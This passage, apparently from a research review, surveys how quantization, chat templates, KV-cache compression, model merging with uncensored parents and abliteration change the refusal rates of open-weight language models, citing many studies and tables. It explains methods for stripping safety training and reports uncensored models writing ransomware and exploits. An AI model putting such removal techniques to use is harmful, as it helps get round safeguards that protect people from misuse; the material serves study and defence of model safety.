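Kaya used two tests. In one, the model had to continue a compliant answer from its first eight tokens. In the other, it received 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around safety training, and wrote its answer from the beginning. At 4 bits, compliance changed clearly in two of the three models, one on each test. The table shows the change in compliance from the original model, in percentage points.

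| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, answer already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MLX, 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| MLX, 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Qwen became more compliant in the default 4-bit copy for Apple's MLX software, while Llama became less compliant. Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Kaya's own ratings of a sample of Qwen's answers suggest a larger increase in compliance, of 19.4 points, but with a margin of error from 6 to 33.

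Neither Q4_K_M copy changed significantly. For Llama, the margin of error still allows an increase in compliance of up to 6 points.

Kaya then tested whether any change to the weights of the same size would have had these effects. The compressed model has the weights *W* + *E*, where *W* is the original weights and *E* is the rounding error. Kaya built models with the weights *W* + *aE* for several values of *a*. Setting *a* to 1 gives the compressed model, ½ halves every error, and −1 reverses the sign of every error. Compliance changed almost in proportion to *a*, by about +4.6 points per unit for Qwen and −7.2 for Llama. When Kaya shuffled the errors or replaced them with random ones of the same size, the average change in compliance was close to zero.

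The effect thus depends on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs between methods and even between two files at the same level. This helps explain why studies disagree. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate 21 points lower than the original's, whereas Kaya's GPTQ copy of the same model complied with jailbreak prompts at a rate 5 points lower, although the two studies also used different prompts and software.

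Perplexity is unlikely to reveal such changes. With half the rounding error, Llama predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as before, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

### Files that people download

No published study appears to have measured refusals in files downloaded from bartowski, mradermacher or LM Studio's community account. Kaya made the tested GGUF files without an importance matrix. Many volunteers' files, including bartowski's copies of Qwen3.8-27B, use one, which changes how the weights are rounded. The model names in Banterhearts' report follow the style of Ollama's registry, so those files were probably Ollama's own conversions.

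*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) did test GGUF files from named converters, but for knowledge of rare words. At Q4_K_M, every model with at least 1 billion parameters could still define the words about as well as before compression, except Unsloth's copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 5 percent. Some 2-bit files were unusable, including one with a perplexity about 2,400 times the normal value, and their pages did not warn users. Unusable files are more a nuisance than a danger, but they show that converters do not always test what they publish.

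Most of these tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) included newer and larger ones, such as Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and found that compressed copies still refused harmful requests. But 24 to 27 percent of their answers to open questions contained unprompted stereotypes, in all eight languages tested. Compression probably explains little of this, because the rate barely varied with the level of compression, and whether it rose at all depended on which model judged the answers.

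For an ordinary Q4_K_M file of a model with at least a few billion parameters, the best estimate is that refusals change by a few points in either direction, which would leave the copy much closer to the original than to an abliterated model. This estimate is less reliable for files made with an importance matrix and for languages other than English. Below 4 bits, large losses are common enough that only testing the particular file would show whether it has them.

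### Chat templates and system prompts

A conversion can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Developers train models to refuse requests in conversations formatted with a particular chat template. If a converter supplies the wrong template, the model receives requests in an unfamiliar format and may respond differently.

Banterhearts ran three small models as compressed GGUF files in Ollama and as 16-bit originals in vLLM. The compressed files were safer by 4 to 25 points. Banterhearts attributes the gap to differences between the template inside the GGUF file and the one in the developer's repository. This is plausible, since vLLM and a third program, TGI, both used the developer's files and gave nearly identical results. But the Ollama and vLLM runs also differed in software and precision, and the automatic scoring agreed with a language model's judgements only slightly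 better than chance.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, removed compression from the comparison by using 16-bit GGUF files. They compared files of three small models from Ollama's registry with the developers' weights on tests of knowledge and social bias. Of 33 results, 20 differed significantly with random sampling switched off, and 27 did with each program's default settings. They could not separate the effects of the template, the tokenizer and the conversion to GGUF.

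A comparison with LangChain, a tool for building applications on language models, isolated the effect of prompt handling. LangChain ran the same weights in the same software as the reference version but prepared the prompts differently. For Llama-3.2-1B, its scores differed from the reference by an average of 4.9 points, almost as much as Ollama's 5.5. None of the tests measured refusals, so the size of the effect on safety remains uncertain.

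*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured harmful answers with and without the chat template, mainly in small models trained to imitate larger ones. Removing parts of the template changed how often the models complied, but no single part had a consistent effect across model families. Someone converting a model therefore cannot assume that a minor template error is harmless, or predict whether it will make the model comply more or less often.

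Some templates also insert a system prompt when the user has not written one. Cohere's template for Command R7B, for example, apparently contains a safety preamble. If a converter leaves this text out, the model loses instructions that its developer may have relied on in safety tests. None of the studies described here measures how this omission alone affects refusals.

### Calibration text and cache settings

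The calibration text could matter too. Ferrara points out that people choose this text to maintain a model's abilities, so nothing in the process specifically protects fairness. The same presumably applies to refusals unless the text includes harmful requests. English-only text, like mradermacher's, might also protect other languages less well. Al Hakim and colleagues found their largest losses in Korean and Arabic with GPTQ and AWQ, which both use calibration text, but did not test whether the text caused these losses.

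*Q-resafe* (2025) examined how using harmless or harmful data during quantization affects a model's safety, including in methods that train the model further. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, such methods tend to reduce safety more than methods that only round the weights. An importance matrix involves no training, so its calibration text probably has a weaker effect. No study seems to have compared refusals in two GGUF files that differ only in their calibration text.

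A user's settings can weaken refusals even if the file is sound. A running model stores intermediate results for the conversation so far in the KV cache, which many programs can compress to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. With a compressed cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. The number of bits at which refusals began to collapse varied between model families, so no single setting was safe for all of them.

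## Merges and what they inherit from their parents

Unlike a compressed copy, a merge has at least two parents. If one of them has lost its safety training, the merge may lose some of it too. How much it loses depends on the proportions in which the parents are mixed, the size of each parent's changes and sometimes the merge method.

The usual tool for merging is mergekit. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), the user writes a short recipe listing the models, the method and the layers to use. Mergekit then matches the models' tables of weights by name and combines them.

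### Averaging, SLERP and TIES

In a weighted average, a weight with the value *a* in one parent and *b* in the other becomes

(1 − *t*) × *a* + *t* × *b*

in the merge, where *t* is the second parent's share. The parents need the same architecture, and people normally choose models fine-tuned from the same original.

Task arithmetic describes such a merge by how fine-tuning changed each parent. Subtracting the original model's weights from a parent's weights gives that change, known as a task vector. The merge is the original plus a chosen fraction of each parent's task vector. If the fractions add up to 1, the merge equals a weighted average of the parents. The fractions can also be negative, and Song and Zheng warn in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) that subtracting the change made by safety training can produce a model without it.

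SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, treats the parents' weights as two arrows, *A* and *B*, and turns gradually from one to the other instead of cutting straight across. If Ω is the angle between them, the merge is

[sin((1 − *t*)Ω) × *A* + sin(*t*Ω) × *B*] / sin Ω.

For two equally long arrows at a right angle, the plain average is 29 percent shorter than either, while SLERP keeps the full length. This difference can disappear when models are fine-tuned from the same original, because they can be nearly parallel. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-3-1B in which every layer was within about one degree of the original. mergekit replaces SLERP with a plain average at such small angles, so the two methods gave almost the same results.

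The proportions can also vary within a merge. The *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025) describes a SLERP merge of Qwen2.5 models with versions trained in Portuguese. The value of *t* varied across some parts of the network, and the rest was mixed equally.

TIES is designed for parents whose changes conflict. It first sets each parent's smallest changes to zero. For every weight, it then picks the direction, up or down, with the larger total change, and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose three parents changed a weight by +0.05, +0.03 and −0.02, and the first step kept all three changes. A plain average would change the weight by +0.02. TIES drops the negative change and averages the other two, which gives +0.04. A related method, DARE, deletes some of each parent's changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. People often combine the two as DARE-TIES.

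### What an equal average leaves

If safety training moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30 and the producer of an uncensored model moved it back to 0.20, an equal average of the safety-trained and uncensored models would set it to 0.25, keeping half of the safety change. The same applies to every other weight the producer restored.

Refusals do not necessarily fall by half, because a model either refuses a request or answers it. The table shows invented scores for four harmful requests. A positive score means the model refuses, and the example assumes that scores change in proportion to the weights.

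| Request | Uncensored parent | Safety-trained parent | Equal average | What the merge does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 5 | 2 | Refuses |
| B | −2 | 4 | 1 | Refuses |
| C | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| D | −4 | 1 | −1.5 | Answers |

The safety-trained parent refuses all four requests and the uncensored parent refuses none, but their average still refuses three. If the safety-trained parent's scores had all been close to zero, as for request D, the average could have answered all four. Real networks are less predictable, because each layer works on the output of the one before and scores don't change linearly with the weights.

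### Tests with an uncensored parent

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that common merge methods can make a safety-trained model less safe when one of the other parents is badly aligned. They used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to rate the merged models' answers to a fixed set of prompts. Later experiments that varied the unsafe parent's share showed a more gradual effect than the paper's title suggests.

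Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, merged three safety-trained models with publicly available uncensored versions of the same models. They sent each merge 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed. This rule matched the researchers' own judgement on 84 of 100 sample answers. The table shows the compliance rate, in percent, for merges made with task arithmetic.

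| Share of the uncensored model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 17.0 | 48.3 |
| 20% | 26.8 | 18.2 | 50.7 |
| 40% | 32.5 | 24.7 | 57.8 |
| 60% | 46.0 | 30.7 | 59.0 |
| 80% | 58.0 | 38.0 | 62.7 |
| 100% | 60.3 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

Qwen's compliance rose roughly in proportion to the uncensored share up to 60 percent. Llama's rose more slowly at first, by 1.2 points with the first 20 percent of the uncensored model, compared with 15 points for the last 20 percent. Mistral already complied with nearly half of the requests before merging, so it had fewer refusals to lose. Ma and colleagues did not test an equal average, but for Qwen and Llama the rates at 40 and 60 percent suggest that it would comply more often than the original and less often than the uncensored parent.

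At a 60 percent share, three other models also became less safe, with compliance rising from 8 to 28 percent for Qwen2.5-14B, from 12 to 42 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and from 2 to 14 percent for Gemma-2-9B. A model can refuse less often without becoming less capable. The smaller Qwen model solved 80 percent of school mathematics problems both before and after the merge, so a mathematics test alone would not have revealed the change.

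The choice of uncensored parent also matters. Ma and colleagues merged other uncensored versions from Hugging Face into Qwen2.5-7B, again at a 60 percent share. One parent, which its maker had retrained to stop refusing, complied with 63 percent of requests by itself, and its merge complied with 47 percent. An abliterated parent, Josiefied v2, complied with 68 percent, and its merge with 62 percent. That merge took on about 42 of the 48 points separating Josiefied v2 from the original model, far more than the parent's 60 percent share. The Llama merge at the same share took on only 14 of 36 points. An earlier version of Josiefied, also labelled abliterated, complied with 21 percent of requests by itself, barely more than the original, and merging it did no measurable harm.

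Results for averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES differed by no more than 3.5 points in these tests. This is limited evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter, because each merge added only one set of changes to an original model, so TIES had no conflicts to resolve.

### Harmless parents and competing changes

A merged model can refuse less often even when none of its parents is uncensored. When Ma and colleagues added 60 percent of a mathematics fine-tune to Mistral, compliance rose from 48.3 to 65.0 percent, more than when they added the same share of the uncensored model. A general instruction fine-tune raised Qwen's compliance rate from 20 to 28 percent. The mathematics fine-tune seemed to make Qwen and Llama safer, but the researchers attribute most of the apparent gain to how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text.

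Choudhary and colleagues tested merging parents with competing changes. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse jailbreak prompts and another to rate how harmful medical requests are. The second copy refused almost no jailbreak prompts. They merged the two in equal shares, then repeated the experiment with a refusal model trained on far fewer examples. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak prompts refused.

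| Model | Refusal training on 262,000 examples | Refusal training on 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal parent | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| Rating parent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Plain average | 81.1 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 81.2 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3 | 29.2 |

In the first experiment, the midpoint between the parents' refusal rates was about 44 percent, but every merge refused more than 80 percent. Accuracy at rating harm fell from 77 percent to 13 percent at best. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the changes made in training. Refusal training had changed each layer four to five times as much as rating training had, and where the two conflicted over direction, TIES kept the direction from refusal training 73.5 percent of the time. With less refusal training, large changes were much rarer, and refusal rates ranged from 29 to 69 percent depending on the merge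 method.

The smaller data set also made the refusal parent weaker, so the second experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. Both experiments used a single small model. Still, they show why a recipe's percentages are a poor guide to a merge's behaviour, since a parent listed at 50% can supply nearly all of the refusals or less than half of them.

A parent may also have no safety training to contribute, as with *base* models, which developers release before teaching them to follow instructions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B averaged with their base models, whose share ranged from 10 to 90 percent. Scores on a test of toxic text worsened as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's own score. Scores for knowledge of hazardous subjects hardly changed, with Qwen's staying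 between 60 and 62 percent.

The paper argues that such merges create no new risk, since anyone can already download the base model, and that a merge is always at least as safe as its base. The first claim has some merit, but the second does not follow from the results. A merge can combine the base model's tendency to answer harmful requests with the other parent's ability to follow instructions, which would make it more useful for those requests than the base model alone.

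Inheritance can also work in a user's favour, and researchers have designed merge methods to keep models safe. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) recovered lost safety by merging a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning.

All of these researchers made their own merges. No published study appears to have sampled finished merges from a hub and compared their refusals with those of their parent models.

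### Frankenmerges

mergekit's passthrough method builds a frankenmerge by copying the parents' layers unchanged. A language model processes text in a fixed sequence of layers, each of which passes its output to the next, so a longer stack still runs as long as the layers fit together. The parents need not descend from the same original, according to Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*.

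The best-known early example is Goliath-120B, which alpindale released in November 2023. Its parents, Xwin and Euryale, are both 80-layer models based on Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Euryale was itself a merge tuned for role-play. *Goliath 120B* describes a recipe that alternates between the two parents in overlapping blocks of layers.

| Block | Parent | Layers used, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Xwin | 0–15 |
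| 2 | Euryale | 8–23 |
| 3 | Xwin | 17–31 |
| 4 | Euryale | 25–39 |
| 5 | Xwin | 33–47 |
| 6 | Euryale | 41–55 |
| 7 | Xwin | 49–63 |
| 8 | Euryale | 57–71 |
| 9 | Xwin | 65–79 |

Goliath 120B combines layers from two 80-layer models, Xwin and Euryale. Euryale's layer 8 follows Xwin's layer 15, and 57 of the 80 layers appear twice, once from each parent. The merged model has 137 layers and 118 billion parameters, and its 16-bit weights take up about 236 GB. Ollama's quantized copy, *goliath:120b-q6_K*, still needs 97 GB.

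Other hobbyists followed the same pattern. Goliath inspired another 137-layer model, made from two different parents, according to the card for *miquliz-120b-GGUF*. Akiba and colleagues observed in 2024 that nearly everyone used a similar recipe and few people had tried to improve it. Goliath is now mostly of historical interest, and no company has offered it on OpenRouter since 30 May 2026, according to the site's *Goliath 120B* page.

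Apparently no one has published a test of whether Goliath or any similar frankenmerge refuses harmful requests. alpindale's model card still has "Coming soon" under benchmarks and does not discuss safety, and Ollama's readme only names the parents. The arithmetic for averaged merges does not apply, because frankenmerges do not average weights. Layers from a safety-trained parent keep all the weight changes from safety training, but they receive input from layers they were not trained with.

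The closest experiment stacked layers without making the model larger. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) combined the lower layers of a safety-trained model with the upper layers of its base model, trying every possible dividing point in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They measured the variety and quality of the text but did not test safety. They warn that a merged model may lose safety behaviour because its upper layers come from the base model.

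Predicting a frankenmerge's refusals from its parents is risky. When the Llama 2 merges wrote stories, those made at 25 of the 31 dividing points used more varied wording than either parent. Stacking may likewise make a merge refuse more or less often than either parent.

### Why people merge

Merging can raise a model's test scores with little computation. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models on tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Merges were common enough there that *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) treated them as one of three basic types among 2,934 models. The paper found that knowing a model's relatives helps to predict its scores, so someone making a merge has some reason to expect high-scoring parents to produce a high-scoring merge. None of the leaderboard's six tests measured whether a model refuses harmful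 requests, so a merge could rise in the ranking even if it lost its parents' tendency to refuse them.

Other makers, such as role-play enthusiasts, care more about style. They combine models whose prose or characters they like and judge the merge by using it. Removing refusals can damage a model's reasoning, so some producers merge the uncensored model with others to strengthen it. The merges in the 10a Labs census most often involve Llama and Mistral models.

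Horwitz and colleagues found that models descended from merged language models had 30 percent more downloads, on average, than descendants of comparable models made in other ways. They don't claim that merging caused the difference, and their map covers only models with a recorded origin. Still, a merge that has lost refusals can pass that loss on to many later models, even though merges themselves account for a small share of downloads.

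### Uncensored parents without a label

Some makers state openly that a merge is uncensored. Naphula does so in the first line of the description of *Ślimaki Tavern 24B v1.3* and warns of violent and erotic content. Others mention it only in passing. Neither the name *L3.1-70b-MeowMix* nor the names of its four parents suggest that the model lacks refusals. The only clue in the description comes when the maker apologizes for the model's poor Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and calls the merge a failed attempt to add those languages to "a base uncensored model".

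The maker of a merge may not know either, because many people build merges from other merges. An account called MergeFuel publishes models intended only for use in merges. A model card usually lists the immediate parents, so an uncensored model two or three steps back can't be traced unless each maker along the way recorded it. Even a recorded parent may appear only as part of a file path, as in bruhzair's prototype.

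## Tests of published uncensored models

A test of an uncensored model can measure whether the model complies with harmful requests, whether its answers are correct and useful, or whether they give someone more help in causing harm than the original model or a web search would. Most published tests measure only compliance. Each of these needs separate evidence, because a model can comply with every request and still give instructions that fail, or give correct instructions that anyone could quickly find elsewhere.

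### Twenty models from the hub

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 uncensored models as their makers had published them, along with five unaltered models. Twelve of the 20 were GGUF files, including seven from mradermacher. On average, the uncensored models complied with 80.0 percent of unsafe requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent.

Some sources cite a lower figure from the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which gave 74.1 percent for the uncensored models and 18.8 percent for the unaltered ones. Both versions list the same 25 models, so the difference must come from how Sokhansanj generated or classified the answers.

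The test used 50 prompts. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, drafted them, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. Sokhansanj avoided standard safety tests because producers may have used those to train their models. All but three prompts were plain requests with no jailbreak attempt. Some asked for obviously harmful material, such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people. Others concerned rules in the European Union or China, with Chinese rules the subject of nearly half of all prompts.

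GPT-5 sorted the answers into six categories. Sokhansanj chose it after testing five models against 300 hand-labelled answers. GPT-5 agreed with the hand labels on whether an answer complied 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 97.3 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 68.3 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. One person wrote the definitions and labelled the answers, so the agreement shows that GPT-5 applied those definitions consistently, but other people might have classified some answers differently.

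"Compliance" here includes vague or partial answers. Averaging the preprint's figures for each model, the uncensored models complied fully with 64 percent of requests and the unaltered ones with 16 percent. The uncensored models gave only partial answers to about one request in ten.

The two averages also cover mostly different models. It is fairest to compare an original model with variants made from it, and the preprint has the figures to do this in a few cases.

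| Original | Original's compliance rate (%) | Uncensored variant | Variant's compliance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 4 | Abliterated | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 12 | Abliterated | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 12 | Abliterated and retrained, 5-bit | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41 | "Uncensored" | 59 |

The Qwen variants complied far more often than the original models. The DeepSeek variant gained only 18 points, partly because the original model already answered two in five requests.

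### Differences by size and family

Sokhansanj found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its compliance. In the preprint, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 variant complied with 88 percent of requests, while an abliterated Llama model with 51 billion parameters complied with 35 percent. But every uncensored model tested had at least 14 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the smaller variants common on home computers.

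The families differed more. The table gives the preprint's average compliance rates, in percent, for uncensored models from each family.

| Family | General prompts | EU rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM | 77 | 81 | 94 |
| Mistral | 76 | 88 | 94 |
| Qwen | 64 | 84 | 84 |
| GLM | 55 | 74 | 89 |
| DeepSeek | 50 | 90 | 74 |
| Llama | 35 | 36 | 56 |

Most of these averages are based on very few models: one for GLM, two each for DeepSeek and WizardLM, and three each for Llama and Mistral. Such figures change easily. For example, the published version lowers DeepSeek's rate on EU rules from 90 to 80 percent.

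Sokhansanj suggests that Llama's variants complied less because Meta's safety training was stronger. However, the unaltered Qwen models refused more often than the unaltered Llama, and Qwen's variants were still among the most compliant. The skill of the person who altered each model may matter at least as much as the model's family.

Compliance rose from almost zero to over 75 percent for harmful instructions such as phishing scripts. It rose least for requests for prejudiced content, which uncensored models often still declined.

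The most compliant model in the test, XortronCriminalComputingConfig, is a merge, and one of its parents, BlackSheep-24B, was also tested. The merge complied with 96 percent of requests and BlackSheep-24B with 88 percent, a difference of about four answers. Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that merging can make an uncensored model more compliant, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

### Requests about terrorism

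A second test of community-made builds found similar compliance. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Two were builds that third parties had stripped of safety training and published on public hubs. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism's director, Adam Hadley, reports that the two builds complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Across all 27 models, 57 percent of answers were full refusals.

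Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up. In 15 percent of answers, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content. Counting refusals by checking only for warnings would classify those answers as safe. Hadley does not name the two stripped builds, so nobody can repeat that part of the test or tell how typical those builds are.

### Safety built in from the start

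In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) examined whether refusals survive abliteration better when developers choose the main training text with safety in mind, instead of leaving safety to the final stage of training. They abliterated ten models themselves instead of downloading altered ones, and gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the change.

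Six of the ten models were versions of the small model SmolLM2-1.7B that an earlier project had trained on different data. The researchers found the following pattern for harmful requests.

| Training data | Refusals after abliteration |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Only text rated as safe | Fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary | Fell sharply, from the highest starting level |
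| Safe and rewritten text, with tags marking harmful content | Stayed high, with a small change |
| Safe and rewritten text, plus example refusals | Fell less than with rewritten text alone |
| All of these combined | Stayed high, with the smallest change |

The version that refused most before abliteration was among the easiest to alter, so a developer who compared only the unaltered models would have picked the wrong design. Agnihotri and colleagues think combining several measures spreads the signals for harmful content across the network, so removing one does less damage.

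The paper also concludes that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since none of the six versions had example refusals as its only safety measure.

The other four models were ordinary releases. Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals, GLM-4 and the standard SmolLM2 also lost some, and Qwen3 lost none. But in Sokhansanj's preprint, two Qwen3 variants from the hub, whose maker had combined abliteration with retraining, complied with 88 and 90 percent of requests. A more thorough alteration therefore worked on Qwen3 where one standard edit had failed, and it could also work on the sturdier SmolLM2 versions.

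To check the automatic judges, two people labelled the answers that all 20 models, original and abliterated, gave to ten prompts. They agreed on 195 of the 200 answers. ChatGPT-5's results correlated with theirs at about 0.98, compared with 0.79 for GLM-4 and 0.75 for a search for typical refusal phrases. Results from the open model GPT-oss correlated negatively. These correlations compare each model's totals, so opposite mistakes on individual answers could cancel out.

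The phrase search tended to overcount refusals because it flagged disclaimers in helpful answers. Some models also misclassified their own output. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all of their answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 classified as compliant.

### Twenty-one models, none resistant

The University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, led a broader study of whether safety training withstands deliberate changes. The team tested 21 popular open-weight models and could modify all of them to get past their safeguards, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool built for the study, which runs the same set of attacks on every model.

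Each model was vulnerable to at least one attack in the set, but not necessarily to all of them. The result also doesn't show that uncensored versions on the hub work as well as those made by specialists. It does suggest that when a model has few good uncensored variants, the reason is a lack of effort rather than the developer's protections.

Developers could run such tests before releasing a model. Hadley knew of no developer of a major open-weight model that had published an attempt to remove the model's safeguards.

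### Ability after removal

Sokhansanj writes that modified models perform about as well as before on harmless tasks, but the 20-model test did not measure this. Its only direct evidence is that few of the modified models' answers were unusable (2.6 percent were nonsensical and 0.6 percent were errors). The unaltered models produced neither.

Hobbyists' comparisons show that the damage varies widely. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a page on Hugging Face, compares 12 abliterated variants of one Google model. One of the worst lost 10.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, and 7.3 points on a test of truthfulness. It also returned empty answers 21.2 percent of the time. Its score in school mathematics fell by only 2.2 points, but that excludes questions it didn't answer.

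That variant carried out 60.8 percent of harmful requests. Another, called apostate, carried out 45.8 percent and lost 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro. The page describes the damage to the first as unusually large for the compliance gained, so removing refusals does not have to cause a heavy loss of ability. Apostate still refused 82 percent of requests about chemical and biological weapons, which someone relying on the label "abliterated" would not expect.

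General tests give only indirect evidence about harmful answers. A variant that keeps its knowledge of chemistry probably answers dangerous chemistry questions better than a damaged one, but a test score cannot show whether any particular answer would work. Compliance tests often cannot show this either. Messenger, for example, cut off each answer at 256 tokens, which is long enough to recognize a refusal but often too short to judge a set of instructions.

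Even a model with limited ability can be harmful. Sokhansanj cites a team that took a basic program written by an uncensored model and developed it into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

### Makers' own figures

Outsiders seldom check the figures that producers publish. Audnai, who offers an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, reports that it refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests. The makers of another version, dealignai, say it produced working ransomware and keyloggers in their tests. Stokel-Walker attributes both claims to the makers, and no independent test of either model appears to have been published.

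Makers' refusal counts are hard to compare because each maker chooses the requests and decides what counts as a refusal. A maker can also adjust a model until it answers the test requests, in which case the count would understate how often the model refuses new ones. Refusal counts don't measure whether answers are empty, evasive or wrong.

In independent tests, some models labelled uncensored still refuse many requests. The abliterated 51-billion-parameter Llama model in Sokhansanj's test refused or failed to answer nearly two thirds of requests, and the early Josiefied model that Ma and colleagues used in merges had a similar tendency to refuse. Others comply with nearly everything, so the label is a weak guide to how often a model will comply.

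### GLM-5.3 with and without its restrictions

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 measured whether the model's output worked as well as whether it complied, which is unusual. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's model between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques did not succeed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models.

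According to Stokel-Walker, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests after the researchers removed its restrictions. Vonk (2026) relays in *Open weights, no brakes* that the removal cost about $1,200. If the requests were comparable, removal raised compliance by at most 36 percentage points over what simple techniques had already achieved with the original model. When a model's safeguards are weak, the main advantage of an uncensored variant is convenience.

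Anthropic measured ability by having models attack software in isolated test environments. A model succeeded only if its exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) worked. Vonk reports these results.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full takeover of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

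The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic had earlier restricted access to Mythos Preview because it could build such exploits. On the second test, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. This fits *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated the two models' cyber abilities as similar.

One Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

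These results are far better evidence of usefulness than a compliance rate is. But they describe what GLM-5.3 can do, and an altered version could do less if the alteration damaged it. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed, so it has an interest in the conclusion. There is little doubt about GLM-5.3's ability, though, because CAISI separately found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

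### Refusals that users may want removed

Some of the additional answers an uncensored model gives are harmless. Sokhansanj's prompts included requests for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty and for a post questioning the Chinese Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Answering them may break Chinese rules, but many users elsewhere would consider a refusal a flaw in the model.

The political prompts raise the preprint's overall compliance rate, which is 74 percent. On the general prompts, the rate is roughly 60 percent when each model family is weighted by its number of models. The political prompts explain only part of this difference, because the general prompts include several requests for prejudiced content, which the models answered less often.

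Security work provides a stronger case for uncensored models. Hugging Face had trouble with closed models after the attack on its systems, and one of the Gemma variants on the comparison page was made to address this problem. It answered 24 of 67 cybercrime requests, compared with 7 for the original, and most of the gain was in technical questions that security testers ask. It refused other requests about as often as the original did.

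Tech Against Terrorism's results show why developers find it hard to separate genuine researchers from criminals. Models complied with 17 percent of requests that stated a wish to do harm, and with 42 percent when the same technical requests gave research as the reason. A genuine researcher would still have failed to get an answer more than half the time, and a terrorist could get the same answers as a researcher by lying about the reason.

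Heretic's developer, Weidmann, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. That is a fair description, but whether the change is harmless depends on the questions people ask. Agnihotri and colleagues' study also offers little evidence that ordinary users need the change, since the models rarely refused the 50 harmless prompts even before abliteration. The case for uncensored models is therefore strongest for requests that look dangerous but have a legitimate purpose.

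Some original models, such as the Mistral model in Messenger's test, rarely refuse requests, so someone who wants a model that answers almost everything doesn't always need an altered one.

### Harm beyond the original or a web search

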